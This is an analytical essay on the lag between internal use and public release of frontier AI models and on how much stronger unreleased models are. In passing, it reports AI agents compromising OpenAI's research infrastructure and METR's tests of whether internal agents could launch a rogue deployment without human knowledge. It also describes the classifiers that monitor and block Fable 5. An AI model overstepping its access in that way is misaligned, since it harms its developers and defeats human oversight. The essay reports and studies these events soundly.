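Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether developers would publicly release models able to contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier AI. They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

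Twenty participants gave clear answers. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20 percent expected public release. The remaining six thought the outcome would depend on circumstances, such as the company's culture or government intervention. In the interviews as a whole, the most common arguments were these:

| Argument | Expected effect | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
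| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Preventing copying or misuse | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Public release | 6 |
| Value of specialized outside uses | Public release | 4 |
| Difficulty of keeping secrets | Public release | 3 |

One argument for holding models back is that computing power may be worth more for research than for serving customers. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a developer would lose money by renting its chips to customers for anything close to cost. A researcher still working at such a company disagreed, arguing that AI developers know little about most other fields and would gain more by selling to people who know those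 fields than by trying to automate everything themselves. A startup founder thought that researchers focused on superintelligence forget how often companies must raise money from investors, who want to see growing revenue.

Several participants described a compromise between release and secrecy: a company could train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller, cheaper models distilled from it. The company would earn revenue, use fewer chips per customer, and avoid exposing the original to copying. It could also sell a version with some abilities restricted. On this view, the public always gets a weaker model than the developer has.

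The percentages are at best a rough guide. The sample was small and not random, and it deliberately included people who had published on self-improving AI. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and one author identified the recurring arguments without a second reader to check the results. They also report that a higher share, 17 of 25 participants, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. That wording covers a gradual trend, so it is easier to agree with than a prediction that such models will stay internal.

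Events since the interviews favor the mixed answers. OpenAI released Astra, which meets the study's broad definition of a research-capable model, even though it gave the company a major advantage. Anthropic sells Fable 5, which has the same weights as the Mythos 5 model its staff use heavily, but it does not plan to sell Model 2.

### How the balance changes as models improve

The research advantage is the incentive most likely to grow. Early access to a model that only helps with programming saves a company some engineering time, but once a model can run experiments and improve its successor, each month of exclusive use may produce further gains that competitors can't buy. Using computing power internally and protecting the model against distillation then become more valuable too.

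Preparing a release also takes work that does little for research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists classifiers, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal review, and extra training for tasks like designing presentations. Even if this work takes no longer than before, it holds research back more when the same staff and chips could be making faster progress. Patel also suspects that companies will hesitate to release models that visibly replace workers, for fear of a public or government reaction.

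Dangerous capabilities will probably cause longer delays too, although Astra's test results suggest that safeguards can improve along with the models. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some of the sources thought the safety problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Neither company announced such a policy, but OpenAI confirmed that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

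Other reasons for delay may weaken. European regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models, and engineering improvements make it cheaper to serve a model of a given ability. Access to the newest models may still be slow, because they tend to be expensive and are now subject to security controls.

User feedback is one reason to release a model, but it is probably less valuable when the model is meant mainly for AI research, because the developer's own staff are then its best testers. Revenue is a stronger reason. Patel argues that a company will earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models, but the company still has to pay its bills in the meantime. Investors might finance the wait if they believe in the plan, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making automated AI research the core of its business.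 Anthropic's computing commitments are far larger than its cash, however, so it still needs customers.

A developer can keep its customers without selling them its best model, as long as the distilled or restricted version it sells matches what competitors offer. A company far ahead of its rivals can therefore sell a much weaker model than the one it uses internally, while a company in a close race has to sell something near its best.

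## How long models are used internally before release

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before any partner organization received it. Few other periods of internal use can be dated so exactly. Developers announce when a model goes on sale, but they mention earlier steps only in passing in system cards and blog posts, often without dates. Outsiders have to estimate the length of internal use from several documents, and the result depends heavily on where they start counting.

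The table lists the dates that are known. A dash marks a step that has no known date or did not happen.

| Model | End of pre-training | First known internal use | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | About September 2022 | — | March 2023 |
| o1 | — | Related project existed by November 2023 | — | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | — | By July 2025 | — | — |
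| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | During late training, day unknown | — | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | — | Before release, day unknown | — | April 23, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | — | Before release, day unknown | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | — | By August 14, 2026 | None | None planned |
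| GPT-6 Astra | — | By August 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | Within days |

### Where the dates come from

Among these models, only GPT-4 has a known date for the end of pre-training. Buck and Anders put it about seven months before the March 2023 release in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a commentary on European law, Pistillo (2026) cites OpenAI's system card as evidence that the model was available inside the company for six months before release. Together these figures suggest that staff received GPT-4 about a month after pre-training ended, though both are round numbers.

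Developers have a commercial reason to keep such dates private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published measurements of the company's pre-training progress only after some thought, because they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

A ten-month lag between internal use and release is often quoted for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Buck and Anders count from November 2023, by which time OpenAI had a project called Q*. The project shows that OpenAI had an early form of the technique, but not that it had the model it later sold. Staff may not have started using o1 itself until well into 2024, so the lag for the model was probably shorter.

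In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company said it did not plan to release a model that strong in mathematics for several months. The model had no product name, so outsiders can't confidently match it to anything OpenAI sold later.

System cards for several 2026 models confirm internal use before release, but the relevant passages don't include start dates. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally "throughout late-stage training", with more and more staff using them. Anthropic also made substantial use of versions of Opus 4.7 before releasing it, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a "pre-final version". In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 the model it used most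 internally, for tasks including coding and data generation, but this doesn't show when that use began either.

Mythos Preview is the exception because Anthropic published the date its first early version became available to staff. METR, an outside organization, tested an early version in March, before the model's restricted release, according to tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*. The public first got a model of that class on June 9, with Fable 5. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes reports from pilot use and examples of staff working with Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 also had a period of internal use, but its length is unknown.

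OpenAI published more about Astra's last weeks before release than about those of its earlier models, but the record does not clearly show when internal use began. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning runs on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6. Most of that computing went to testing new safety and security measures, so the runs show that the model existed but not that staff were using it for their own work. On August 1, OpenAI credited new mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra", according to *GPT 6*, a timeline on the website LifeArchitect.ai. This is the earliest dated evidence that the model was used for real work, although it presumably produced the results before OpenAI announced them.

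The end of Astra's lag is also slightly uncertain. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a phased release on September 3, at first only to businesses. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and through its API "over the coming days". On September 5, Sottiaux wrote about Astra's value to his team and described the time before general availability in the past tense, so wide access had probably arrived by then.

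### How the starting date changes the answer

The same few models yield very different lags:

| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Q* known to exist | General release | About 10 months |
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | General release | About 7 months |
| GPT-4 | Internal availability | General release | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | General release of Fable 5 | 105 days |
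| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | Restricted release | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | July 20, start of the reported training runs | Start of phased release | 45 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 1, first dated work | Start of phased release | 33 days |

The end of pre-training is the right starting date for measuring how long a company knew something that the public did not. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, can forecast how strong the model will be. A developer therefore has a fair idea of the model's strength before anyone can put it to useful work. First internal use is the right starting date for measuring how long a company benefited from a model that its competitors lacked.

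Even "first internal use" can mean either first use by a small group or wider availability to staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted deployment before they became more widely available to staff as coding agents. A handful of engineers may therefore have had Astra well before most of their colleagues. Anthropic's date for Mythos Preview refers to an early, unfinished version.

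A company also doesn't get full use of a model on every day of the lag. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On August 7, it restricted Astra further because of the model's hacking ability. The following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. OpenAI used Astra much less for part of those 45 days, although other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

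Plotting models by release date, as outsiders usually do, can also distort charts of AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) does this with Pachocki's data, which measure how badly OpenAI's raw models predict a fixed sample of its codebase. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A shrinking lag between training and release could explain some of the change, because the releases would be closer together than the training dates. If OpenAI had cut its lag by two months during the nine months after the acceleration began, the training dates would span eleven months and the error would have fallen by about 0.128 a year, still nearly six times the old rate. A cut of that size would therefore explain only a small part of the acceleration.

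### What the median is worth

Strictly defined, release lag is the time from a model's first regular internal use to the general release of that same model. Even rough dates are available only for GPT-4, with a lag of about six months, and Astra, with a lag of at least a little over a month. Including more cases requires a looser definition.

Estimates of how long models are used internally before release depend heavily on which start and end dates are chosen, even when the evidence is nearly the same. Counting from the earliest dated sign of a model, or of the technique behind it, to general release gives roughly 1.5 months for Astra, 3.5 for Mythos Preview (treating Fable 5 as its public version), 7 for GPT-4 and 10 for o1, with a median of a little over five months. Counting from first known internal use to the first announced release of any kind leaves out o1 and gives 33 days for Astra,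 42 days for Mythos Preview and six months for GPT-4, with a median of six weeks.

The five-month figure also depends heavily on which cases are included. The median of the remaining three cases is seven months without Astra or Mythos Preview, and three and a half months without GPT-4 or o1.

A simple calculation shows how little four cases can establish. Suppose they were independent random draws from all the lags at leading developers. The true median would lie outside their range only if all four fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of

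2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

If these four models were a random sample, the range of 1.5 to 10 months would contain the true median with 87.5 percent confidence. That range is too wide to be much use, and the sample was not random. All four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, over a period in which release practices changed, and were included only because somebody disclosed a date. Delays of six weeks and of six months have both happened, but these lags can't establish which is typical or how long Google and the Chinese developers wait.

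### Models that never come out

Pistillo points out that a company can use a model internally for its entire life and never offer it to anyone else. An average of release lags leaves out such models because they have no release date, however long their developers benefit from them.

Anthropic's August risk report described two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2, which staff used heavily, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant for internal use only. Anthropic published the report on August 14, but it covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff were therefore probably using Model 2 by mid-July. Anthropic had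 still not released it by December 5, 113 days after publishing the report.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. By December 5 the August model was at least 96 days old. That date may refer to training or testing, so staff could have started using the model later.

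Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They record that each of these patients survived *at least* a certain time, because dropping them from the results would make the disease look deadlier than it is. The same method can be applied to the 2026 models. Among released models, the lag was 45 days for Astra and 105 for Mythos Preview, a median of 75. Including Model 2, at 113 days or more, and the August model, at 96 days or more, raises the median to at least 100 days. The exact figure means little with four cases, but including the two unreleased models can only raise the median, because both lags already exceed 75 days.

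Not every unreleased model should be counted this way, because most of Anthropic's exploratory versions probably offer customers nothing they would miss. Model 1 hardly matters to the public if it is no better than Mythos 5 and few employees use it. Model 2 was better than anything Anthropic sold that summer and staff relied on it, so it does matter.

### Has competition cut lags to weeks?

Buck and Anders think that long delays before release are now rare. They guess that an outside researcher would learn about as much by joining a leading AI company as by seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff they asked gave similar answers. Most of that advantage comes from knowing how companies train models to behave safely and how they make decisions. Early knowledge of new models counts for less, because companies now release them fairly soon after training and testing. Buck and Anders attribute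 the shorter delays to competition. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for seven months because it was far ahead, and they doubt that it could do so again.

The 2026 dates partly support them. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for about six months before release, while Astra went on sale about six weeks after its first reported training runs, even with a delay for extra security work. Astra's true lag was longer if staff were using it before July 20, but they would have to have started in early March to match GPT-4's six months.

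Mythos Preview fits less well, but Buck and Anders treat it as a minor exception because Anthropic published test results about a month after internal use began (the actual gap was six weeks). That is reasonable if the question is what outsiders know, but the public had to wait 15 weeks to use a model of similar ability.

The selection of examples also makes lags appear to have shortened more than they have. GPT-4 and o1 are famous partly because OpenAI held them back for so long, and nobody has collected the lags of less notable models from the same years. Recent models can be included only if their lags were short, because a lag isn't known until the model is released. If a company began using a model in September 2026 and takes ten months to release it, the lag will not be known until July 2027.

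Because progress has sped up, a shorter lag may not leave the public closer to the frontier. To keep the public no more than 3 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as with GPT-4, a company now has to release a model within 11 weeks of starting to use it internally. Astra probably met that standard, depending on when staff began using it. Mythos Preview did not, because its 15-week lag amounts to 4 points at the recent pace of progress.

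Companies also start on the next model almost as soon as they release the last one. Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview in the same month that the company released Opus 4.6. OpenAI began testing GPT-5.6 internally on April 30, a week after releasing GPT-5.5, according to *the openai trajectory*, an unsigned blog post and not a strong source. Anthropic's dates allow a rough estimate of how often the public had access to the company's best model. Customers had nothing equal to Mythos Preview from February 24 to June 9. Fable 5 then gave them an equal model, at least outside the fields that its safeguards blocked, until Anthropic began using Model 2 internally. Even if that happened as late as August 14, customers were behind for 105 of 171 days, or 61 percent of the time. If it happened by July 15, they were behind at least 74 percent of the time.

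Buck and Anders expect the trend toward quick releases to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models are speeding up its research. Such a company would feel less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for its own work. Model 2 looks like an early case of this, but Anthropic did not have a secure lead when it chose to keep the model private. Less than three weeks after the risk report appeared, OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

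## How much stronger the unreleased models are

The best evidence of how much stronger private models are than public ones comes from early 2026, when four companies let an outside organization test models they were using internally. Evidence from later in the year is more striking but harder to interpret. It consists mainly of one unreleased model's test scores, a series of mathematical results, and what employees told a reporter.

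### What four companies showed METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It first had to find out how capable the agents were.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models between February 16 and March 16, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also shared the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer, along with private information about the models' abilities, their internal use and the pace of progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the tests used, which were six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges. These challenges included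 hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight.

In findings published on May 19, METR judged that none of the models the companies had shared was significantly more capable than the best model publicly documented by then. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as when an agent rewrites an existing program or looks for security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

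"Publicly documented" is a looser standard than "released". In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. By May 19 anyone could read about Mythos Preview, but only a few dozen organizations could use it. If METR used it as the point of comparison, as seems likely, the finding means that no participating company had a much better model in early March. Ordinary customers still had much weaker models, since Fable 5 did not come out until June.

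Public knowledge also had time to catch up before METR published. METR's access ended 64 days before publication, so a company could have been two months ahead of public knowledge in March without contradicting the finding. Measured from the start of the access period, the lead could have been 92 days. The comparison therefore limits the lead over what outsiders could read about to roughly two or three months, but it provides little evidence about the lead over the models they could use.

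METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed its participation. The report names four companies, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymize private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it did not note the removal of some supporting details. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report does not show which had the largest private lead.

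These limits affect the details more than the broad finding. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. If METR had known of a model far beyond Mythos Preview, it would have had trouble leaving it out, because the model would have been highly relevant to an assessment of what internal agents could do. The larger uncertainty is whether every company shared its best model, which an outside tester can do little to check.

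### Model 2's two scores

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave outsiders rare figures on Model 2, which the company did not intend to sell. Staff used Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic called the model a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

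Model 2's scores on two measures suggest very different gaps. On the CoBench test, it scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from the report. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

CoBench measures how well a model can diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers faced. The model receives a copy of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the engineers solved the problem, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers eventually identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could completely replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and perhaps much more. Model 2's score was a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's score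 to 85 percent.

A model that became much better at debugging Anthropic's systems but didn't improve at anything else would gain a lot on CoBench and very little on AECI, which covers many fields. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it was meant for internal work, and that AECI therefore understates how useful it was to the company. If he is right, Model 2 was several releases ahead for Anthropic's purposes, even though its lead for other users would have been about one month.

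The scores disagree less than they seem to, however, because percentage points on a single test are not the same unit as points on the index. The formula behind Epoch's index allows a rough conversion. With C again standing for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope, the formula becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

Model 2's gain on CoBench, from 50.3 to 62.8 percent, raises the left side by about 0.51. Anthropic has not published a slope for CoBench, but the two benchmarks described earlier, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The gain corresponds to 2.4 index points with the steeper slope and 6.4 with the shallower one, or between two and five and a half months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. This is more than the one month that AECI implies, but the difference is smaller than a direct comparison of 12.5 percentage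 points with 1.5 index points suggests.

CoBench has also ranked models in ways that Anthropic distrusts. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, higher than Mythos 5, which came out later. When Anthropic ran a slightly larger version of the test for its September system card, Mythos 5.1 scored a little below Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to stop investigating sooner. A difference of a few points on CoBench may therefore reflect how a model tends to work, though a difference of 12.5 points is hard to explain that way.

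AECI is imprecise for other reasons. Anthropic estimates its uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. For Mythos 5 the range is more than nine points wide. A lead of 1.5 points may still be meaningful, because each recalculation scores all the models together, so errors that raise one recent model's score probably raise the others' scores too. The difference between two models may therefore be more reliable than either score, though Anthropic does not report a range for the difference.

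Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer register gains in capability, so the company could have a better model without being able to show how much better it is. METR, which saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other internal data, was more concerned than Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

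### When the public caught up with Model 2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, less than three weeks after it disclosed Model 2. The company confirmed that the new model was neither Model 1 nor Model 2. The published scores don't clearly show whether the new model was better.

| Model | Availability | CoBench, August run | AECI (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
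| Mythos 5 | Restricted; same weights as Fable 5 | 50.3% | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Model 2 | Unreleased | 62.8% | 1.5 above Mythos 5 in August |
| Opus 5 | General release | No comparable score | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | Restricted; same weights as Fable 5.1 | No comparable score | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

On AECI, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in September, while Model 2 had scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 in August. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than Model 2 in general ability, but a one-point difference is too small to be conclusive, and Anthropic re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models. Mythos 5.1's score is also based on 46 benchmarks, compared with 97 for Mythos 5.

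Fable 5.1 probably gave customers general ability close to Model 2's, but not the same skill at the work Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 for. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, whereas it had called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks.

The next release probably closed that gap. On September 23, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks where a program or a clear measurement can confirm success. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests a successor to Model 2. Customers received it on November 9 as Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) introduced Mythos 5.2 as the world's most powerful model.

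The risk report covers Anthropic's models up to July 15. Counting from that date, customers waited about seven weeks for a model as capable as Model 2 if Fable 5.1 was its equal, and nearly four months if they had to wait for Fable 5.2. Astra's release in early September may have ended the wait for customers willing to switch to OpenAI. These dates fit a lead of a few months at most, and don't support the idea that Model 2 was a generation ahead of everything on sale.

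### Larger gaps where answers are easy to check

METR's tests of both new Claude models before their release show that the size of the gap depends on the task. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks the models' research abilities. It concluded that the model was likely more capable than any then available to the public.

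Mythos 5.1's advantage was greatest on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It did markedly better there than Fable 5 and Opus 5. It was still below expert level on two tasks that required more judgment. One was to do open-ended research and write a report, and the other was to reason about conceptual arguments. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had noticed the same weakness.

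A program can time a speedrun automatically, so a company can use reinforcement learning to train a model on similar tasks many thousands of times. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized its models' training for tasks of this kind. A new model could then improve greatly on the speedrun without improving as much at choosing a research question or noticing that a plan is bad. METR relied mainly on the speedrun, along with information from Anthropic, to judge Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. If an unreleased model is described as "much stronger", the improvement is likely to be in work that a computer can grade.

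### Mathematics by unreleased models

Mathematics is such a field, and unreleased models produced public results in it in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. In November, according to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

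These results are good evidence that a gap exists. Anyone could already buy access to Astra or Fable 5.1, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have made an outsider famous, yet nobody outside Anthropic found one first. The October manuscripts are harder to dismiss as luck, because the model made progress on hundreds of problems at once.

They do not show how many months ahead the models were. Heavy computation and large numbers of agents working in parallel also contributed, and most outsiders could not have afforded the same effort even with the same model. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

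1 − (1 − p)^N

Someone who sees only a finished proof can't tell whether it came from a strong model or from a weaker one that made more attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one solution in 100 tries. A model that succeeds a tenth as often has about the same chance in 1,000 tries.

This works only if somebody can pick out a correct attempt among many failures. A computer can often do that in mathematics. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a program can check line by line, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. An agent can use such a checker while it works, discard a failed proof and try again. This is harder with a business strategy or a theory of history, because checking an answer takes about as much judgment as producing it.

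For a very hard problem, making ten times as many attempts has about the same effect as making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. By Epoch's formula, a model would have to score about 11 index points higher to match that improvement if the problem behaves like ARC-AGI, and 29 if it behaves like WeirdML. At 14 points a year, those gains would take about nine months and two years, respectively. An open problem in mathematics may behave like neither benchmark, and repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the benefit of extra attempts could be smaller. Still, anyone who used a model's proofs to estimate how recent it is, without knowing how much computation went into them, could easily be wrong by a year.

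Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the October results mean it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. The single prompts make it less likely that skilled human guidance explains the results, but one prompt can start a very long computation. Measuring the gap would require giving a public model the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing, then comparing the two success rates.

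Specialization may matter too. Mills describes the Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis only as a "research" version. It may have been an early version of a general model that Anthropic will later sell, or a model the company had trained further for mathematics. A mathematician also worked with it, and the result doesn't show how much that person contributed.

An impressive result by an unreleased model can come from a product that is only weeks from going on sale. Astra, for example, reached customers about a month after its first mathematical results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing before release. It also took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check every step. Customers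 could then use the same model, at least outside the fields its safeguards restrict.

### What employees say

In Mills's November 24 article, the more than two dozen sources who described the debate over withholding future models also said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. They described rapid advances in reasoning across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Mills reports that the models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

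Two dozen sources at two competing companies are unlikely to have invented the same story, and some of them had direct knowledge of the models. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies address safety and do not dispute that the models are stronger. The mathematical results also support part of the account.

But the article is better evidence that insiders believe the gap is large than of how large it is. The sources gave no test scores, and "far more powerful" could describe almost any gap. An engineer who sees a model finish in an hour a task the previous one could not do at all may reasonably call it far more powerful, even if the two are only a few months apart on the trend. People worried about safety, as many of the sources were, are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and they have a reason to stress how strong the models are. Other sources may have heard about the models' abilities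 from colleagues.

The four fields they named are also among those where models improve fastest, because many of the answers can be checked. Even if their account is accurate, the gap could be much smaller in tasks such as giving legal advice or judging which of two research plans is better.

### From spring to autumn

Mythos Preview was the strongest unreleased model in March that outsiders can now identify. It was far ahead of anything on sale but only months ahead of Fable 5. In August, Model 2 had a small lead in general ability and a larger one in Anthropic's own engineering work. By November, employees of two companies were describing models so capable that they doubted anyone could release them safely.

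Anthropic's scores up to September do not show a general acceleration in AI progress, which would be the obvious explanation for a widening gap. Mythos 5.1 scored above the trend that held before Mythos Preview by about the same margin as other recent models. The company concluded that capability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. It also acknowledged that its measures would be slow to detect a very recent acceleration in its research. If the gap did widen, the cause therefore either came after the summer or mainly affected kinds of work that carry little weight in a broad index.

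The quality of the evidence also changed. The spring finding of a small lead over documented models came from testers with access to four companies, while the autumn claims of a large lead come mostly from the companies' own results and their employees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, for August to October 2026, among past assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research rather than how its private models compare with public ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

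METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 are the clearest independent measurement from the autumn. They show that on September 23, three weeks after Fable 5.1 went on sale, Anthropic already had a model that was substantially stronger at work that can be checked. The public received it 47 days later, and Mills's article appeared 15 days after that. If the sources were comparing the companies' newest private models with Fable 5.2 rather than its predecessor, Anthropic had opened another large gap very soon after closing the last one.

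## Capability withheld from products built on the same model

A company can release a model and still withhold some of its capability, as Anthropic did by giving Fable 5 stricter safeguards than its twin, Mythos 5. A company can also leave a feature switched off, limit how long the model works on each question, or sell a smaller version. Outsiders can't detect these gaps from release dates and can detect only some of them from public benchmarks.

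### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 has extra safeguard classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and the development of frontier language models. In cybersecurity, a first check monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the request. If Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have turned on this fallback.

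Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to learn what the model could do and Fable 5 to learn what customers would get, and it published scores for both on only a few benchmarks:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder version) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
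| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a compiled program) | 84–93% | Not reported | 79–88% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1% | Not reported | 40.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 78% | Not reported | 40% |
| Firefox 147 (producing a working attack) | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

The two products score at most half a point apart on ordinary programming and computer use, and both beat Opus 4.8 by about 11 points on SWE-bench Pro. A customer who never works in a restricted field therefore gets nearly everything the model can do.

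Terminal-Bench is the only test in the table on which both products have scores and the classifiers made a visible difference. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials. If it had performed at its usual standard in those trials, and Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5 in the rest, Fable 5 would have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9 percent

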